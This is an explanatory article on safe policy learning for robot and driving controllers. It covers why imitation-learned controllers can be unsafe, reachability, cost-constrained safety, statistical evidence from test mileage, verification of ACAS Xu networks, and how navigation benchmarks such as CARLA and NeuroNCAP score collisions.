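# Safe policy learning for navigation and other safety-critical systems, and why controllers that imitate safe experts can still be unsafe

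## What is an imitation-based controller, and what counts as safe?

Safe policy learning is the study of controllers that learn a task from data and must meet safety conditions while doing it. The controller is usually a neural network. It may steer a car, fly a drone or move a wheeled robot through a building. Typical safety conditions are avoiding obstacles, staying on the road or keeping below a set speed. The field draws on machine learning for the networks and on control engineering for ways to show that a machine cannot leave a permitted region.

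Imitation learning is a common way to build such a controller. Engineers record someone who already does the task well, then fit a network to the recording, so nobody has to write down what good driving is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easy to show and hard to specify. But leaving good behavior unspecified causes trouble for safety, and the network quite often hits things even if the expert never does.

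### Copying an expert

A vehicle driving straight at a wall illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, here the distance to the wall and the speed. The *action* is what the controller chooses, here an acceleration between −5 and +5 m/s². The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Here, acceleration changes the speed, and speed reduces the distance. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that maps each state to an action, such as "brake at 4.5 m/s² once the wall is within 12 m." A policy can also be a neural network, which computes the action from the state using a large set of adjustable weights, written θ.

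The *expert* is the person or system that the policy copies. It can be a scripted controller or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. In the wall example, it could be a log of the car's distance from the wall, its speed and how hard the driver braked, recorded ten times a second.

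Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, cuts the demonstrations into single state-action pairs and treats them as an ordinary prediction problem: given this state, predict what the expert did. When actions are continuous quantities such as braking, the usual measure of error is the mean squared difference

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert a_j-\pi_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2$$

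where M is the number of recorded pairs, $a_j$ is the expert's action in state $s_j$, and $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ is the action the network would choose there. Training nudges θ in whatever direction makes L smaller. That is the whole objective. The wall does not appear in it, and neither does any condition that the car must not touch the wall.

Suppose the expert is 12 m from a wall, moving at 10 m/s, and brakes at a steady 4.5 m/s², stopping after 11.1 m. One controller trained to copy the expert brakes at 5.0 m/s² throughout, and another at 4.0 m/s². Both are off by 0.5 m/s² at every moment, so they have the same squared error, 0.25, and behaviour cloning does not favour either. The first stops 2 m short of the wall, but the second needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the wall at 2 m/s.

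Real imitation errors are less regular than a constant offset, and they tend to grow as the imitating controller reaches states that the expert never visited (compounding error). But even without compounding error, the loss can fail to reflect a collision.

### Implicit and explicit safety

Cloning a careful driver gives what one can call *implicit safety*, because the learner's only information about safety is the driver's behaviour, with no stated constraint, cost or penalty. *Explicit safety* is stated as a constraint on training, a cost for each violation, or a filter that corrects actions while the system runs. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the words differently. There, an explicit constraint has a formula that a computer can check, and an implicit constraint is so complex that the check itself has to be learned.

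Implicit safety can fail before training starts, either because the expert breaks constraints that the learner should respect or because the expert is safe but has a different body from the learner, as when a robot learns to walk from recordings of people. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives both as reasons for constrained imitation learning, which keeps the imitation loss and adds a condition that the policy must meet. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, define that condition separately for each training state. The network's output must lie in the state's set of actions that leave the vehicle able to stay within its limits afterwards.

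Cao and Borrelli's racing experiment gives an early measure of how well implicit safety works. The expert was a planner that re-optimised its path at every step as it drove a simulated car round an L-shaped track. It was quick, at 5.17 seconds a lap, but in 31 of 120 episodes it broke the limits by straying more than 0.55 m from the centreline or pointing more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. In testing, a filter that swapped unsafe actions for nearby safe ones removed all the violations and added about 0.05 seconds a lap. Cao and Borrelli then trained networks to copy the filtered expert, and these copies still broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes. That was less than half as many as the 55 of 360 for copies of the unfiltered expert.

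### The braking example

A car can be past saving without having broken any rule yet. To talk about this, control engineers divide up the possible states.

The *failure set* contains the states that violate a constraint, such as those in which the car has hit the wall. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set plus every state from which no available action can prevent a later failure. The *safe set* contains all states outside the tube, from which some sequence of actions keeps every constraint satisfied from then on.

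A car braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2a). At 10 m/s with maximum braking of 5 m/s², that is 10 m. If the car is 8 m from the wall, it has not crashed, but even under full braking it will hit the wall 1.1 seconds later at 4.5 m/s. This state is outside the failure set but inside the tube. At 12 m and the same speed, the car is in the safe set, but the driver has only 2 m, or 0.2 seconds, before full braking is the only way to avoid the wall.

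*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through the same example in general form. For a car moving toward the wall, the boundary of the safe set is the same curve, so the car must be at least v²/(2a) from the wall. Safety therefore depends on speed as well as distance. A car 30 m away at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop and will hit the wall, while a car 8 m away at 8 m/s needs 6.4 m and can stop in time.

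The tube also depends on the vehicle, while the failure set does not, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. If a wet road halves the available braking, the stopping distance at 10 m/s doubles to 20 m, so the car at 12 m is now in the tube even though the wall has not moved. Disturbances can also enlarge the tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube by the worst disturbance that the model permits over a chosen time horizon. If a downhill slope could reduce the car's braking by 1 m/s², the car would need 12.5 m to stop, so at 12 m it would again be in the tube.

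A vehicle in the safe set is able to stay safe, but a bad policy can still take it out of the set. For example, a policy that holds the car's speed for 0.3 seconds takes it from 12 m to 9 m and into the tube. Cao and Borrelli explain that for a policy to be safe, the vehicle must start in the safe set and every action the policy chooses must keep it there. A control barrier function is one way to turn that requirement into a test on each action. With two state variables, the set's boundary can be drawn by hand. For realistic robots among irregular obstacles, finding it takes heavy computation, which Derajić describes as too demanding to repeat for every new scene while the robot drives.

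### Three meanings of "safe"

So far "safe" has meant that nothing ever goes wrong. Much of the literature means something weaker. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations, and three of them are enough to see what is at stake:

1. The constraint holds at every step of every run.
2. The constraint holds throughout a run with a stated probability, for example 99%.
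3. Each violation has a cost, and the expected total cost per run stays below a limit.

The third is the one behind the constrained Markov decision process, the standard set-up in safe reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error on a reward. It asks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \ell$$

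Here r is the reward for doing the task, c is the cost, ℓ is the limit on cost, and 𝔼 is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later steps count for less. The formula keeps reward and cost separate, so finishing quickly cannot make up for exceeding the limit, but violations carry no penalty while the average cost stays below it.

Suppose each step in violation costs 1, the limit is 5, and there is no discounting. Compare three policies:

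| Policy | Average cost per run | Holds at every step? | Clean run with 99% probability? | Average cost at most 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never breaks the constraint | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Breaks it for 3 steps in every run | 3 | no | no | yes |
| Breaks it in 1 run out of 200, for 2,000 steps | 10 | no | yes | no |

The second policy meets the cost limit of the constrained Markov decision process, even though it has never completed a clean run. The third policy's runs are almost always clean, but it exceeds the limit because, in the rare run that isn't, the robot gets stuck somewhere forbidden and keeps accumulating cost.

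The definitions are related because, as Wachi and colleagues use in their analysis, the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. An average of at most 0.01 violations per run therefore guarantees that at least 99% of runs have no violations, though the policy may be more cautious than necessary. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a well-chosen cost can imply the probabilistic requirement, but that the two are not equivalent. Discounting weakens the link further. With γ = 0.99, a one-step violation at step 500 counts for less than 0.007, so a policy that is certain to crash at that point satisfies a limit of 0.01.

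Researchers use expected cost partly because it is convenient. The sum of costs has the same mathematical form as the sum of rewards, so existing algorithms carry over, whereas Wachi and colleagues describe the probability constraint as quite challenging to solve directly. An overall budget is also right for some problems, though it does not suit collisions with pedestrians very well. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before the battery runs out.

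### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In *open-loop* evaluation, researchers feed a policy recorded situations and compare its outputs with what the expert did, so the policy's actions don't affect what comes next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such tests as inexpensive and reproducible, but unable to measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the policy acts in a simulator or on a real vehicle, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes the two by the states on which the policy is scored, which are the expert's in an open-loop test and the policy's own in a closed-loop test.

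The copy that brakes at 4.0 m/s² where the expert brakes at 4.5 crashes into the wall in closed loop. In open loop it shows a small, steady error and never gets near the wall, because each prediction starts from the expert's recorded position.

Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found something similar when they tested VaVAM, a model that plans a car's path from camera images, in a photorealistic simulator. Plans from episodes with a collision were closer to the human driver's path (median 1.2 m) than plans from completed episodes (median 2.0 m). The two groups of episodes contain different situations, so this isn't evidence that copying people more closely causes crashes. In a cleaner comparison, on the same scenes, they smoothed the middle of each planned path without moving its endpoint. This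 moved the plans by about 3 cm on average relative to the human path, which is very little by open-loop standards, but the closed-loop driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6.

Some open-loop measures are more informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a closed-loop driving score and a newer open-loop score that combines safety checks with progress along the route. The progress part alone correlated at 0.83 and the collision part at only 0.45, though eight methods are too few to rely heavily on either figure.

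## Why is a good average record not enough in safety-critical systems?

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause other irreversible damage. Aircraft controls, railway signals and driving software are examples. A film recommender that picks badly one time in a hundred is still a good product, and its engineers can learn from every mistake. But a car that brakes 100 times a day and does so correctly 99.99% of the time fails about once every 100 days, and its engineers can't let it crash repeatedly to find out why.

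Serious failures are also rare, which makes them hard to measure. In the United States about one person dies for every 92 million miles of driving, so a million miles of recorded driving has only about a 1% chance of including a death. Even a controller ten times as deadly as the average human driver would have a 90% chance of completing a million-mile test without killing anyone.

### What a clean record can show

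Suppose a system fails in each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of N trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If a robot completes 300 runs without hitting anything, we can be 95% confident that it hits something in at most 1% of runs. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 collision-free runs.

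Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far a driverless fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate. Dividing 3 by the rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

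That is the easiest case, in which nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing around 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show the cars were safe by test-driving alone before releasing them to the public.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, lists about 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. That is almost RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. RAND's distance would be enough only if no one died, and Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. RAND's comparison rate is also a national average over all kinds of road, while Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). And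 most of this evidence came from carrying paying passengers, not from the testing before release that Kalra and Paddock had in mind.

The injury figures are stronger evidence. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes, against a human benchmark of about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, or 13% of the benchmark. If the benchmark is fair, Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than people do. For injuries of any severity, Waymo reports an 82% reduction. These reductions are the company's own figures, though Quartz notes that the research behind them was peer-reviewed.

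All such calculations assume that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), describes the RAND argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used." Driving software changes with each release, so a fleet's total mileage combines miles driven by many different controllers, and only the last few million may come from the current one.

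### Targets and rules

Aviation aims for much lower failure rates than any of these. Under US and European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the probability of dangerous combinations, which only works if backup parts fail independently of each other.

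Road vehicles have a similar scheme in ISO 26262, the main standard for their functional safety (protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics). For its most demanding class of safety goals, the standard sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour.

These rates are for hardware, which wears out or breaks at random. A software flaw produces the same failure whenever the triggering situation comes up, so for software both industries rely mostly on a development process in which developers trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. A cloned network fits badly into this process because cloning is attractive for letting developers avoid writing the requirements down.

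European Union rules from 2022 on approving automated driving systems suggest a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for the whole system. At 25 miles an hour, that is a bit over a third of the US human death rate, and showing that a system meets it would take 750 million miles of driving without a death. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves cars to EU vehicle law, though later vehicle rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. US federal regulation works more after the fact. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects and can require a recall.

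### Proofs, statistical bounds and test records

The car approaching a wall can illustrate the kinds of evidence that a developer might offer instead of, or along with, mileage.

A *proof about a model* covers every case in the model. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, it stops within 10 m, and no trial is needed to show this. But the proof assumes the 5 m/s², so it no longer applies on a wet road, where the car can't brake that hard. Run-time safety filters give guarantees of this kind.

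A *statistical bound* doesn't require a model of the brakes. If 3,000 randomly chosen approaches produce no collision, the collision rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the trials are independent, the controller stays the same, and later use involves the same mix of situations. If nearly all the trials took place on dry roads, the bound is of little use in a rainy city.

A *test record* is a list of what happened, for example that the car stopped in 20 chosen scenarios. It is correct as long as the log is accurate, but by itself it supports no claim about whether the car will stop next time. Such a claim also needs either a statistical argument or an engineer's judgment that the scenarios cover what matters. Most benchmark scores are test records in this sense.

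### ACAS Xu, a copied controller under proof

Researchers have applied all of these to ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Engineers computed the best advice in advance by solving a Markov decision process and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. To replace it, the developers trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. This is a very clean case of imitation because the expert is the table, which provides plenty of demonstrations and always gives the same advice for the same situation.

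Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will reach the same altitude. A mistake can be worse than having no system at all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that wrong advice could steer the aircraft toward the intruder.

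Katz and colleagues wanted to prove things about these networks for every possible input in a region, which no amount of sampling can do. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a function inside the network that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A toy network with one ReLU shows why. Let it choose the braking at distance d from the wall as

$$b(d)=5-\max\big(0,\;0.5\,(d-10)\big)$$

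and suppose the requirement is at least 4.6 m/s² everywhere between 8 and 11 m. Tests at 8, 9 and 10 m all give 5 and pass. A verifier splits the problem in two. Up to 10 m the ReLU outputs zero, so braking is 5. Beyond 10 m the formula is the straight line 5 − 0.5(d − 10), which falls below 4.6 after 10.8 m. The requirement is false, and d = 11 is a counterexample.

One ReLU gives two cases, so the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that breaks the requirement, using an extended version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows ReLUs to have wrong values and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into a ReLU's two cases only after repairing that ReLU five times. If the search ends without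 finding an input that breaks the requirement, the requirement holds for the whole region.

They tested ten requirements, and the results were mixed:

- Two requirements say that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Both held in all 42 networks tested.
- One, on the score for "clear of conflict" when a much slower intruder is far away, held in 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.
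- A related one, that "clear of conflict" must never score worst in such a situation, failed in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.
- Another, that a network should never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, also timed out.

Four more requirements, each tested on a single network, held. The last requirement, which is the most relevant to copying, failed. After a "weak left" advisory with plenty of vertical separation, the network should either continue the weak left or declare the conflict over. Reluplex found an input where it did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

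Checks of this kind have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu category, proving 139 requirements and finding counterexamples to 47. The rules allowed at most six hours for the whole category, an average of under two minutes per question.

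Rounding is still a problem for verification. Katz and colleagues used fast approximate arithmetic and state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee a correct result. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. For an input very close to the boundary of a requirement, the answer can depend on the software running the network.

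A larger gap is that all these requirements apply to one output at a time. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft move between outputs. This is again the difference between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation.

Bak and Tran (2022) studied the closed-loop question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed and an aircraft that follows all advice instantly, all of which make the system's task easier. They then worked backward from every near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance at the same altitude, to the earlier states from which the networks' advice leads to one. This set of states is at least as large as the backward reachable tube, since it can include states that a better controller would have escaped. They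 rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, and replayed the collisions they found on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back toward a collision. In another, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder wraps around from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider that jump a likely root cause. They tested the networks, so their result doesn't show whether the original table would have done better in the same encounters.

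Random testing finds these cases only by luck. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as in an earlier evaluation of the networks. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. By the 3/N rule, a batch with no collisions supports a collision rate below 2 in a million for encounters drawn at random in the same way. That bound does not apply to an aircraft that regularly flies in the conditions that lead to a collision.

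Bak and Tran also used this method to prove a narrower result, that a version of the system with rounded inputs has no collisions when aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just outside that range, they found a collision when the system used the original networks.

### Traffic violations by driverless and assisted cars

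On public roads, a controller can break a rule many times before anyone gets hurt. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall, of about 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving," software that drives under human supervision. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a car entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year later Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reported that the agency was also reviewing a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles.

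NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of at least the first phase of the school-bus case. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars would stop or slow for such a bus and then drive on too early. According to the company, the software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do, and afterwards it sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as being in the way and needing to move.

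NHTSA records that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before that release. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new software, so those miles provided no evidence about it. Strigini's assumption rules out this kind of change to the system.

The problem would not have shown up in Waymo's crash statistics either, because none of the 12 related citations the company knew of involved a collision. The citations spanned about seven weeks, and NHTSA puts the fleet's driving at two million miles a week, so the rate was close to one citation per million miles.

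Waymo updated all affected cars by November 17, 2025, and filed the recall in December. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while students were boarding. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove on. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, so matching the average driver there would have been a low standard. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

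In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a software fix was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that followed it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

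## What do safe navigation benchmarks measure?

Developers cannot drive every new controller for millions of miles, so researchers compare controllers on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, a simulator or physical course to run them on, and a rule for scoring each run. These rules treat collisions very differently. Some allow a robot a limited number of violations. If a car hits a pedestrian but finishes its route, some rules give it half marks and others give it zero.

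### Simulated robots with a cost budget

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 as a common test for safe reinforcement learning. Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University released in 2023, has largely replaced it and keeps its main tasks. A simple robot moves around a flat arena, usually with a simulated lidar (a laser range sensor) that reports without error how near each kind of object is and in which direction. Four of the tasks involve navigation:

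- **Goal:** reach a marked spot, after which a new one appears elsewhere.
- **Button:** press the highlighted button among several.
- **Push:** push a box to a marked spot.
- **Circle:** run around a large circle as fast as possible without crossing boundaries that cut off part of it. The path with the highest reward lies partly outside the boundaries, so the robot has to give up reward to stay safe.

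The main dangers in the first three tasks are hazards, round patches of floor that the robot can drive through. Each step inside a hazard normally adds a cost of 1. Harder levels have more hazards and, depending on the task, add fragile vases, pillars or moving objects.

The simulator returns the reward and the cost as separate numbers, so researchers can also hide the cost from the learner and use it only for scoring. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses this setting, in which the learner receives rewards and safe demonstrations but never a cost.

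The usual limit, which goes back to Safety Gym, is an average cost of 25 per run. A run of the Goal task lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time inside hazards and still count as safe. For example, it could cut through a hazard for five steps on each of five trips.

Researchers have also built offline datasets on these tasks, the best known being DSRL, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. The learner trains on recorded runs without using the simulator, and is then tested in the simulator at several cost limits (20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks). Published tables usually divide the cost by the limit and treat anything up to 1 as safe, so a policy that scores 0.9 at a limit of 20 counts as safe with a cost of 18 per run. The datasets deliberately include high-cost runs. A policy that clones every run copies the violations too, so a standard baseline clones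 only the runs below the limit.

### Physical robots and people

The BARN Challenge, held at the robotics conference ICRA since 2022, gives every team the same small wheeled robot with a flat-scanning lidar. The robot has to cross a field of densely packed obstacles, first in simulation and then, for the finalists, on physical courses. A run with a collision scores nothing. Under the 2022 rules, a run without one scored

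$$\frac{T^*}{\min(\max(T,\,4T^*),\,8T^*)}$$

where T is the time taken and T\* is the time needed to drive the shortest path at top speed. The best possible score was therefore 0.25. A robot that always took five times T\* averaged 0.20, as did a robot that took four times T\* but hit something in every fifth run.

Every BARN course has a way through, so the challenge never tests whether a robot stops when there isn't one. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, point out that scores based on reaching the goal cannot distinguish a correct stop at a too-narrow gap from a failure. They tested a learned navigation policy on a simulated warehouse robot, with aisles that narrowed until the robot no longer fit. The policy stopped at blocked gaps in only one of three kinds of aisle. Two fine-tuned versions passed more of the open gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at blocked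 ones, so a test with only open gaps would have counted them as improvements.

SocNavBench (Biswas and colleagues, 2021) places a simulated robot among pedestrians who follow paths recorded in real public places. The benchmark measures the robot's collisions, how close it comes to people, and how much time and energy it uses. The simulated pedestrians cannot react to the robot, so if it cuts across someone's path, that person walks into it, whereas a real person might stop or step aside.

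### CARLA, where penalties multiply progress

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with computer-game graphics. On its public Leaderboard, a controller follows set routes through towns and on freeways, using up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is

$$\text{driving score}=R\cdot P,\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

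where R is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type j, and $c_j$ is that type's coefficient. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. Straying more than 30 m from the route ends the run without a further penalty.

Three very different controllers can get the same score:

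| Controller | Route completed | Infractions | P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | hits one pedestrian | 1/(1 + 1.0) = 0.5 | 50 |
| B | 100% | runs four stop signs | 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5 | 50 |
| C | 50%, then a wrong turn | none | 1 | 50 |

Until March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor. CARLA changed the rule because participants had learned to gain points by stopping early. Suppose a controller hits one vehicle in each fifth of the route. Under the old rule, with a factor of 0.6 for each vehicle collision, stopping after two fifths gave 40 × 0.6² = 14.4 points, while finishing gave 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8. Under the current rule, stopping there gives 16.7 and finishing gives 22.2. Under both rules, the first vehicle collision on a completed route lowers the score by about 40 points, and the fifth lowers it by only four or five.

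Scores under the old rule were very low. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the best score on Leaderboard 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100. CARLA advises against comparing old scores with new ones.

Bench2Drive also runs in CARLA, but each of its routes is short and contains a single situation, such as a merge or a parked obstacle, so that a failure is easier to trace. It still multiplies the driving score by a penalty factor for each infraction. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the collision factors as 0.5 for a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.65 for other objects. Bench2Drive reports a success rate too, which is the share of routes a controller solves correctly. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that this rate doesn't depend on how bad the failures are. By late 2025 the leading learned controller, TFv6, had a driving score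 of 95 out of 100, which leaves little room to tell the best controllers apart.

Bulat and colleagues found a case where the driving score clearly rewards the wrong thing. They parked two cars on either side of a road in CARLA and moved them closer together over 12 steps, until the gap was too narrow to drive through. Each controller made 36 runs, 12 of them at widths where it should have stopped:

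| Controller | Mean score, all runs | Mean score, blocked runs | Blocked runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 67.8 | 52.2 | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 64.3 | 39.1 | 0 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 62.7 | 36.1 | 12 of 12 |
| Rule-based expert | 59.2 | 37.8 | 0 of 12 |

TFv6 and BridgeDrive scored less than two points apart, but one stopped every time and the other hit the parked cars every time. SimLingo also hit them every time and still ranked above both controllers that stopped. A car that forces its way through loses points for the collision but can still earn points for the rest of the route, which a car that stops cannot.

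Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, *decision accuracy*. It averages the share of open cases that the controller passes without contact and the share of blocked cases in which it stops. A controller that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5. Over a wider set of situations, the rule-based expert scored 0.74 and the best learned controller, TFv6, scored 0.60. Even the controllers that stopped at blocked gaps rarely waited for an opening in oncoming traffic before turning left.

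### Crash tests from recorded drives

CARLA's images look like a game. Several newer benchmarks instead reconstruct real streets from recordings and render what the cameras would see as the controller drives. NeuroNCAP does this to stage near-certain crashes. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, took 14 recorded drives and inserted another vehicle that was standing in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. If the controller's car kept its speed and steering, it would crash after about four seconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations. Avoiding the crash earns 5 points, and otherwise the score is

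$$4\cdot\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\Big)$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the controller does nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested two well-known networks, UniAD and VAD, which plan a path from camera images. Both networks also output the objects they detect, so each could be tested with a correction step that pushes the planned path away from those objects. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple rule that used the same detections and braked when something was less than two seconds ahead.

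| Planner | Score out of 5 | Collisions, average | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 0.73 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, no correction | 0.66 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, with correction | 1.84 | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, with correction | 2.75 | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 2.67 | 68.7% | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

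The stationary results are the strongest evidence against both networks. Without correction, both usually drove into a stopped vehicle that they had detected. At 5 to 15 m, UniAD detected it 97% of the time and VAD every time, and a two-second braking rule using VAD's detections avoided 94% of these crashes. The usual open-loop test did not reveal this problem. On the original recordings, the planned paths hit an object within three seconds in only 0.21% of cases for UniAD and 0.11% for VAD.

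The last two rows also have similar scores but different collision rates. The braking rule crashed in 68.7% of runs and corrected VAD in 50.7%, but the braking rule hit things more slowly. Rewarding slower impacts is reasonable because they injure fewer people, but it means that the score alone does not give the collision rate.

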